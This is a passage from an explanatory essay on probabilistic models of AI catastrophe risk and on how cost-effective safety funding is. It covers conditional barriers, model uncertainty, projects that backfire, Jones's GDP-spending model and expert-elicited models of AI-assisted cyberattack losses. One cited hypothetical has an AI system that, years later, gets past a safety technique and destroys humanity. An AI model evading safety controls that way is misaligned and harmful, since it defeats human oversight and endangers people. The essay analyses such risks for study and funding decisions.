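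Strictly, the formula already covers this, because each probability is supposed to be conditional on the earlier barriers having failed. Grossi argues that someone with no strong views is likely to write 50% for the last barrier without thinking about what the other failures imply. Silver made the same mistake with the last two stages, but here it makes a barrier look stronger than it is, which lowers the estimated risk.

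Grossi also considers adding a fifth barrier for ways to survive that nobody has thought of. Giving it a 50% chance of failing halves the risk to 3.1%. If it were really four separate barriers, each with a 50% chance of failing, the risk would be 0.39%. Nobody can count unknown barriers, so he doubts that anyone can put a number, or even a range, on the total risk. A funder has to act on some number anyway, but his argument is a good reason not to treat the four-barrier estimate of 6.25% as a neutral starting point.

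### Allowing for a flawed argument

One way to act on a model without trusting it completely is to give its rivals some weight. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the observation that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability is

P = P(sound) × p + P(flawed) × q

where p is the probability that the argument gives and q is the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of a catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

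They wrote with physics in mind, especially calculations showing that particle colliders are safe. Even there, a one-in-a-thousand chance that an argument is flawed may be optimistic. One study they cite estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting. An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model leaves out something important, or its calculation contains a mistake. For AI risk, the model is the main worry, and a reasonable estimate of the chance of a serious flaw is much higher than 1%.

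Suppose a funder has 80% trust in a six-step model that gives 1.6%, and puts the other 20% on alternatives that average 20%. The overall risk is

0.8 × 1.6% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.3%

About three-quarters of the total comes from the models the funder thinks are probably wrong. An ordinary average is appropriate because models with incompatible structures can't all be true.

The correction is much weaker in the other direction. With 80% trust in a model that gives 20%, and alternatives that average 1.6%, the overall risk is 16.3%. The first funder's estimate more than triples, while the second's falls by less than a fifth. Doubt about the structure therefore matters most for very low estimates of risk. (It matters as much for very high ones, where it can greatly raise a small chance of survival.)

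The formula's result still depends on the choice of q. Lowering q from 20% to 5% would reduce the 5.3% to 2.3%. Asking people for the overall probability directly, or building a model in which survival requires several conditions to hold, gives the funder some basis for choosing q. Ord and colleagues add that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt, since both would have to be flawed. Two models of AI risk are rarely that independent, because the people who build them tend to share assumptions about how AI will develop.

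The formula also works for the effect of a project. With 80% trust in the running example's four factors, the programme's mean risk reduction falls from 13 to 10.4 in a million if the programme does nothing on average in the alternatives. If it instead increases risk by an average of 50 in a million in the alternatives, the mean falls to 0.4 in a million.

### Projects that raise the risk

The four factors could never have produced that result, because a product of positive numbers is always positive. However pessimistic the estimator is about p, f, w and c, the programme appears to do some good. Yet safety work can backfire. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that steps against one danger may worsen another. For instance, restricting access to the most advanced models makes some kinds of misuse harder but may also concentrate power in the few organisations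 that keep access.

In a starker example from Cappelen and colleagues, a safety technique stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technique and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that anyone should cause or allow accidents, and they accept that preventing a particular accident may barely change the chance of a ban. But the example shows how a project could do what it was designed to do and still raise the risk.

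A failed attempt at a ban could also do harm, as Grossi argues. Suppose alignment has a 50% chance of failing and, if it fails, oversight also has a 50% chance of failing, for a risk of 25%. A campaign has a 20% chance of winning a lasting ban. If it loses, it leaves safety researchers short of money, and oversight becomes 70% likely to fail. The risk is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 28%. Adding the ban as a third barrier without changing the other two would instead give 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%.

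To include harm in the running example, the estimator can treat the product as the size of the effect and add a separate chance that the effect is harmful. If that chance is 30% whatever the size of the effect, and the harm would be as large as the benefit, the mean falls to 0.7 − 0.3 = 40% of its former value, from 13 to 5.2 in a million. The cost per basis point rises from $77 million to about $190 million. A funder with a threshold of $100 million per basis point would reject the programme, even if the chance of harm were only 12%. The cost per expected life saved rises from $93 to about $230, still far below the cost for GiveWell's top charities.

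A 50% chance of harm reduces the expected benefit to zero if the harm would be as large as the benefit. If the harm would be three times as large, a 25% chance is enough. Possible harm also makes simulations less reliable, because positive and negative draws largely offset each other while their spread stays about the same. With a 30% chance of harm, the standard error from 5,000 draws rises from 12% of the mean to about 31%.

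The chance of harm may also depend on the size of the effect. A small research project that achieves little probably can't do much damage, whereas one that changes how leading companies build AI could do a great deal of good or harm. In the running example, the bottom half of outcomes contributes only 2% of the mean. If 30% of all outcomes were harmful and all of them were in that half, the mean would fall by less than 4%. If instead half of the 5% of outcomes with the largest effects were harmful, and no others were, the overall chance of harm would be 2.5%, but the mean would fall by two-thirds, to 4.3 in a million.

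## What published models with full distributions report

The running example's numbers are invented, so they can't show how skewed real estimates are. Several people and organisations have published models of AI risk, or of work to reduce it, using their own judgements about each factor. In most of these models, the mean is well above the median. But in a model of national spending on AI safety, the mean is only about half the answer from point estimates.

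### National spending with diminishing returns

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) calculates what share of its GDP the United States should spend each year to lower the chance that AI causes human extinction. He assumes the danger comes once, after about ten years, and that safety spending until then reduces people's consumption. In his model, the country should raise spending until the expected years of life added by another dollar are worth only as much as the consumption people give up. He values a life at about $10 million, as US government agencies do, and the main version of the model counts only people already alive.

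A rough version of the argument multiplies three factors:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of GDP that goes to safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of average consumption. Cautious guesses of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life give an s of 1.8%. The full model replaces the fixed effectiveness with a curve on which each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. Its five uncertain inputs all have uniform distributions.

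| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of that risk that money can remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Part of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the danger comes | 10 | 5 to 20 |

With the baseline values, spending a full year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and the best share to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year. Jones also drew the inputs from their ranges 10 million times and worked out the best share for each draw. The average was 8.1%, and the median appears to be 6.4%, judging from the labels on his chart.

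The best share is not a product of the inputs, so the product-of-means rule does not apply. The average best share can therefore differ from the baseline result of 15.8%, even though the baseline values are at or near the averages of their ranges. With the other inputs at baseline, a 1% risk justifies spending 15.8% of GDP, while a 2% risk justifies 23.2%, which is less than twice as much. If the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, the best shares average 11.6%, although the average risk is 1%.

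The best share is lower when spending is assumed to be either much less or much more effective. If a year's GDP would eliminate 20% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the best share falls to 7.2%, because the money achieves too little. If it would eliminate 80%, the best share falls to 12.5%, because less money is enough.

Each draw behind the 8.1% average gives the best share for a government that knows the true value of every input, including the draws in which it knows that spending is pointless. A real government has to pick one share without knowing those values, so it should choose the one with the best average outcome across all the draws. With the same ranges, that share is between 10% and 11% of GDP.

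Jones emphasises that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most cases. One percent is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson's (2026) interview with him. In the simulations, the best share was at least 1% in 65.1% of draws and zero in 33.1%. Less than 2% of draws fell in between, so the finding is almost the same as saying that some spending is justified in about two-thirds of draws.

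Under Jones's approximate test, spending is worthwhile if the product of three factors is above 1: the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years, and the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of GDP. At baseline the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so if the risk were a fifth as large, the best amount to spend would be zero.

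How often the test fails depends on the shape of the distributions as well as their limits. With the other inputs at baseline, the full model justifies some spending if a year's GDP would eliminate more than about 15% of the removable risk. The probability of that is 85% under the uniform distribution, but it would be 27% under a log-uniform distribution from 0.1% to 99%. There is little evidence for choosing between the two, because nobody has spent money on AI safety on this scale.

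The simulation also treats the inputs as independent. If spending removed the smallest fraction of the risk when the risk was highest, it would be worth less. In the extreme case, where the two inputs move in exactly opposite directions, the average removable risk falls from 0.5% to 0.33%. Other changes raise the average best share, to 18.4% when counting as many future people as are alive today and to 20.7% when letting the risk range up to 10%.

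### Offsetting a subscription and helping animals

A donor who pays for a chatbot built a smaller model in 2025 to estimate how much to give to AI safety charities to offset the harm of the subscription. The donor believes that subscription revenue helps AI companies build dangerous systems sooner. The model has four inputs:

- each dollar of revenue raises a company's valuation by about $7 at the median, although one company raised money at 36 times its revenue;
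- companies raise and spend new capital worth 5% to 20% of their valuation;
- the leading companies will spend about $66 billion in 2026;
- cancelling the harm of all that spending would take 10 to 100 times the $30 million to $100 million a year that safety groups spend now.

The calculation is then

donation per dollar = rise in valuation × share raised × cost of cancelling the harm ÷ $66 billion

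The mean is $0.87 and the median is $0.06. For a $20 monthly subscription, that is a donation of about $17 at the mean and $1.20 at the median. If the result is roughly lognormal, its log-spread is about 2.3, a little more than in the running example, and the top 5% of outcomes account for three-quarters of the mean. Setting every input to its highest listed value gives $1.09, not far above the mean. The middle values give only about $0.02, so the model's actual distributions are probably wider or higher than the written description suggests.

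The median is too low for someone who wants to prevent, on average, as much harm as the subscription causes. But the mean is probably too high. The cost of offsetting the harm is the inverse of what a donated dollar achieves, so averaging it overstates the cost, as it did with costs per basis point. If the ranges for the cost are 90% intervals of lognormal distributions, donating about $0.47 would offset the harm on average. The donor chose $1 per dollar as a round number and admitted having no idea what the total cost was.

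In March 2026 the same donor compared general work on alignment with work on making aligned AI good for animals. The animal work matters only if someone solves alignment and the resulting AI would otherwise be bad for animals. On the other hand, it is probably cheaper, and almost nobody has paid for it yet, so early money may attract more. The progress that a dollar buys for animals, compared with a dollar spent on general alignment, is

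12% × 30% × cost advantage × field-building multiplier

The 12% is the chance that someone solves alignment, and the 30% is the chance that an aligned AI would be bad for animals by default. The cost advantage has a 90% interval from 3 to 30, and the multiplier is probably between 1 and 10.

The published mean is 1.7, with a 90% interval from 0.22 to 5.1. Treating the two ranges as lognormal 90% intervals closely reproduces that mean and interval, and gives a median of about 1.1. The animal work therefore comes out ahead on the mean but is close to tied on the median.

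If the ratio is inverted, the same formulas imply that general alignment work achieves about 1.5 times as much as the animal work on average, so each option seems better than the other. The published direction is right if the cost advantage doesn't depend on how expensive general alignment turns out to be. If it does, a better method is to estimate the average progress per dollar for each kind of work and then divide.

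The donor's other comparison counts only benefits to animals, which general alignment work also provides if aligned AI treats animals well by default. On average, the animal work comes out 2.7 times as effective as general alignment work, with an interval from 0.34 to 7.9. If the field-building multiplier is fixed at 1, general alignment work instead comes out 1.5 times as effective as the animal work.

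The donor recognised that the two probabilities were linked, because both came from a view about current alignment methods, but the model treats them as independent. The model should use the chance that AI would be bad for animals *given that* someone has solved alignment. Methods good enough to solve alignment might also be better for animals. If that lowered the chance from 30% to 15%, the mean of 1.7 would fall to about 0.9.

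### A career estimate with fixed inputs

The first-year student's estimate of an AI safety career, whose inputs appear in the first section, has no distributions. Users choose one value for each input from a menu. The default choices imply that someone who graduates in 2029 and works for 3.6 years would do as much good as someone donating $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities.

The model does link two of its inputs, because the date when human-level AI arrives determines both how long the career lasts and how much a donation to GiveWell's charities is worth. If AI soon ends poverty, many of the children the donation saves would have survived anyway, and if AI kills everyone, the donation adds only a few years of life. These possibilities reduce a donation to about 74% of its usual value, which raises the cost of saving a life from $4,000 to about $5,400.

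The stated defaults don't multiply to the published result. Adding 1.7 researcher-years to 15,000 is about 0.00016 of a doubling. If each doubling removes 5% of a 0.75% risk, and 30% of the added work would not have been done by anyone else, the probability of catastrophe falls by about 0.018 in a million. With 90 billion people at stake, that is about 1,650 expected lives saved. The published career total of $13.6 million, before the adjustment to the value of donations, implies about 3,400 lives at $4,000 each. At least one setting in the calculator therefore probably differs from the description.

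That discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. Replacing the mistaken 0.75% with the forecasters' actual 25% would raise the $5.1 million a year to about $170 million. Using 0.38%, the figure from forecasters with strong track records, would lower the $5.1 million to about $2.5 million. Reducing the effect of each doubling from 5% to 3% should lower the $5.1 million to about $3 million, although the student's post gives $1 million. After the correction, the student endorsed the result only as an illustration of what a sceptic's assumptions imply.

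Commenters raised two objections that widening the ranges of the existing inputs wouldn't answer. One was that safety research may do harm, for example by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. The student suggested modelling this as a 90% chance that each doubling lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%, which would cut the expected benefit by a fifth. The critic replied that understanding why past work had been harmful, and how to avoid repeating it, mattered more than adjusting the model.

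The other objection was that someone deciding between research and a well-paid job could donate to AI safety instead of global health. A commenter who had made a separate estimate thought that far less than $1 million a year to AI safety would do more good than $5 million to GiveWell's charities. If that is right, the well-paid job becomes the better choice at a much lower income than the headline figure.

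### Rare successes and harmful projects

Rethink Priorities' tool for comparing charitable causes has the possibility of harm built in. Users supply a distribution for each input, and the tool samples the inputs independently. In each simulation, it also randomly determines whether the project has any effect and whether that effect is good or bad. The placeholder values for a very large AI safety project give it a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it has an effect, it has a 70% chance of lowering the risk and a 30% chance of raising it. The increase is 30% as large as the reduction from a success would have been.

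The expected effect is therefore 2.7% × (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3), or about 1.6% of the effect of a success. Removing the possibility of harm would raise it only to 1.9%. The median effect is zero. One user was surprised that a project costing over $10 billion had no effect in more than 99.6% of simulations, and another thought that so much money should buy a better chance of success.

Drawing events at random makes the results much noisier. In the running example, the programme has a 13 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe. If a simulation drew at random whether the programme prevented one in each round, it would record about two successes in 150,000 rounds, and one such simulation in seven would record none. The standard error would be about 72% of the mean, compared with about 2% if the simulation averaged the reduction in risk across the same number of rounds. Rethink Priorities accepted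 the noise because it wanted to show how often a project achieves nothing, which matters to risk-averse donors.

A commenter asked why the tool used simulation when it could calculate many of the products exactly. The developers answered that simulation works for any model they might later build, while exact methods work only for some. One of them later wrote code for exact and numerical calculations, but adapting the tool to use it would have taken a long time.

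When users let the future extend far beyond the default limit of 1,000 years, the value of preventing extinction depends mostly on how long humanity survives and how fast it spreads through space. The tool assumes that humanity expands at the same speed in every direction, so the volume it settles grows with the cube of the speed. Cubing the speed triples its spread on a log scale. If the 90% interval for speed runs from a tenth of the median to 10 times the median, the interval for volume runs from a thousandth of its median to 1,000 times its median, and the mean volume is nearly 7,000 times the median. Even for shorter-term projects, Rethink Priorities found that rare combinations of extreme inputs supplied much of the expected value.

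Because the model is so skewed, its treatment of links between inputs is a serious weakness. The developers warn that if projects are more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would spread quickly, the expected value of reducing extinction risk could be hugely negative. They had no particular reason to expect such a link, but thought the possibility should make people hesitate to accept the results. They also say that the tool can't support definitive comparisons between causes, covers only some kinds of project and doesn't account for uncertainty about its own structure. They think a distribution with arbitrary limits can give false confidence.

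Some users thought the defaults were far too cautious. One commenter suggested that if humanity survives its current dangers, the future could be worth 10⁷⁰ happy lives. Another calculated that a population of today's size could reach that total only if the long-term extinction risk were about 10⁻⁶⁰ per century. The first commenter replied that the population would be much larger. Neither number comes from data, but either would determine the result of any calculation that included it.

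### Cyberattack models built from experts' answers

The most detailed published distributions concern AI-assisted cyberattacks. In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by powerful states. Each model estimates annual losses as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

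The chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities of up to 14 steps, such as getting into a network and moving between its computers. Each probability assumes that the previous step succeeded.

Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. They judged each factor at several levels of AI ability, each described by the hardest task an AI system could complete on a test of hacking skills. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in between. They answered again after a discussion. Language models playing five imaginary experts supplied the estimates for the other eight attacks.

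Murray and colleagues fitted beta distributions to the probabilities. For quantities without a natural limit, such as the number of attackers, they used a *PERT distribution*, a version of the beta that runs from a lowest value a to a highest value b. If the most likely value is m, the mean of the distribution is (a + 4m + b)/6. For example, a quantity between 1 and 100 whose most likely value is 10 has a mean of 23.5.

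They treated each best guess as the most likely value (the *mode*), because research on expert judgement suggests that people tend to report the mode. The mode is a third possible meaning of "best guess", besides the mean and the median, and for a skewed factor it can be far below both. If the person who estimated w in the running example meant 0.1% as the mode, and the log-spread was still 1.40, the median of w would be about 0.7% and its mean about 1.9%, seven times the mean used so far.

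Each round of the simulation takes every factor from one expert. For the ransomware model, the mean loss based on the human experts' answers was above the 75th percentile, so if the distribution is roughly lognormal, the mean is at least 2.5 times the median. The human experts' estimates of how much AI would increase losses were also much higher than the language models' estimates, in places more than ten times as high.

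Losses became more uncertain in almost every model as the assumed AI ability increased. Murray and colleagues compared attackers with no useful AI, with the best systems of October 2025, and with AI that could complete the hardest test tasks they had selected. The human experts' answers became steadily more skewed at higher levels, which makes sense because they had never seen AI at the highest one. The language models' answers showed no such pattern. AI has advanced a lot since October 2025, so the highest level is probably now more relevant than the middle one.

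In two of the nine models, giving attackers the AI of October 2025 lowered the expected losses. This was partly because the language models predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because they gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the ones they had received for attacks without AI. Narrowing a skewed range lowers its mean. For example, suppose the damage from an attack has a median of $1 million and a 90% interval from $100,000 to $10 million, which gives a mean of $2.7 million. If an estimator thinks AI raises the median to $1.5 million but gives an interval from $500,000 to $4.5 million, the mean falls to $1.9 million. Comparing a risk before and after some change can therefore mislead if the width of the ranges changed without a good reason.

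Murray and colleagues tested one part of their process by secretly changing three of the 12 probabilities in a model before sending it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. That is encouraging for estimates of familiar attacks, but it can't show whether anyone can predict the effects of AI that doesn't yet exist. Experts gave ranges for the average damage of an attack, but a few catastrophic attacks might cause much of the harm. Murray and colleagues therefore think their method probably underestimates the total risk, and they recommend modelling catastrophic attacks separately.

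All nine models estimate a risk, which corresponds to p in the running example. To estimate what a project achieves, someone would have to run a model with and without the project and compare the losses. That is easy for some projects. If a new defence makes one necessary step of an attack a tenth less likely to succeed and changes nothing else, expected losses fall by a tenth, however uncertain the losses are. It is harder to estimate whether companies would adopt the defence, whether attackers would switch to another method, and whether someone else would have developed it anyway.

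### Which inputs drive the results

The table compares the models. The median for the animal comparison is the one calculated above.

| Model and result | Distributions | Links between inputs | Median or point estimate | Mean | Most influential inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones: best share of GDP | Uniform | None | 15.8% from baseline values; median about 6.4% | 8.1% | Size of the risk; share that money can remove |
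| Donation to offset $1 of chatbot subscription | Wide ranges | None described | $0.06 | $0.87 | Cost of cancelling the harm |
| Animal work compared with general alignment | Ranges for two factors, the rest fixed | Noted but left out | About 1.1 | 1.7 | Cost advantage; field-building multiplier |
| Value of a safety career per year | None | Shared date for human-level AI | $5.1 million | None | Probability of catastrophe; effect of each doubling |
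| Rethink Priorities: large AI project | Chosen by the user | Mostly none | Zero | Unstable over long futures | Survival time; speed of expansion |
| Murray and colleagues: losses from ransomware | Beta and PERT | One expert per round | Not reported | Above the 75th percentile | All four factors |

Different ways of deciding which input matters most can disagree. The simplest is to change one input at a time and see how far the result moves. In Jones's model, raising the share of risk that money can remove from 20% to 80% moves the best share of GDP to spend from 5.9% to 20.8%. This method is easy to follow, but the ranking depends on how far each input is changed. It can also mislead when an input's effect on the result changes direction, as the effect of spending effectiveness does in that model.

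For a product of independent lognormal factors, a better measure is each factor's share of the squared log-spread, such as the 45% for w in the running example. When the factors aren't lognormal, *Borgonovo's delta* measures how much, on average, learning one factor's true value changes the distribution of the result. The scale usually runs from 0, which means the distribution doesn't change, to 1. On that scale, w would score about 0.28 and c about 0.11.

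Murray and colleagues calculated this measure for the four main factors in their nine models. Learning the value of any one factor left most of the uncertainty, and all four contributed to a similar degree. Research on a single factor would therefore reduce uncertainty less in these models than in the running example, where w contributes noticeably more uncertainty than the other factors.

They used a different measure, *Shapley values*, to find which factors explained the increase in expected losses due to AI. This method averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could change. When the factors are multiplied, this amounts to comparing the logarithms of their increases. If AI doubled the number of attackers and made each success eight times as damaging, losses would rise 16-fold, with a quarter of the increase credited to the number of attackers and three-quarters to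 the damage. No single factor was the main cause in all nine models, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

A factor can explain the rise in losses without explaining much of the uncertainty about them. If everyone agreed that AI would exactly double the number of attackers, that factor would have a large Shapley value even if learning the number of attackers barely narrowed the range of losses.

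Measures of spread also miss any input that the modeller entered as a single number. In the comparison between animal work and general alignment, the cost advantage and the field-building multiplier each account for half of the squared log-spread, and the 30% chance of a bad default accounts for none. Yet halving that 30% would halve the result and reverse the recommendation. Every input in the career estimate is a single number, so its measured spread would be zero, even though correcting one input changed the answer 33-fold.
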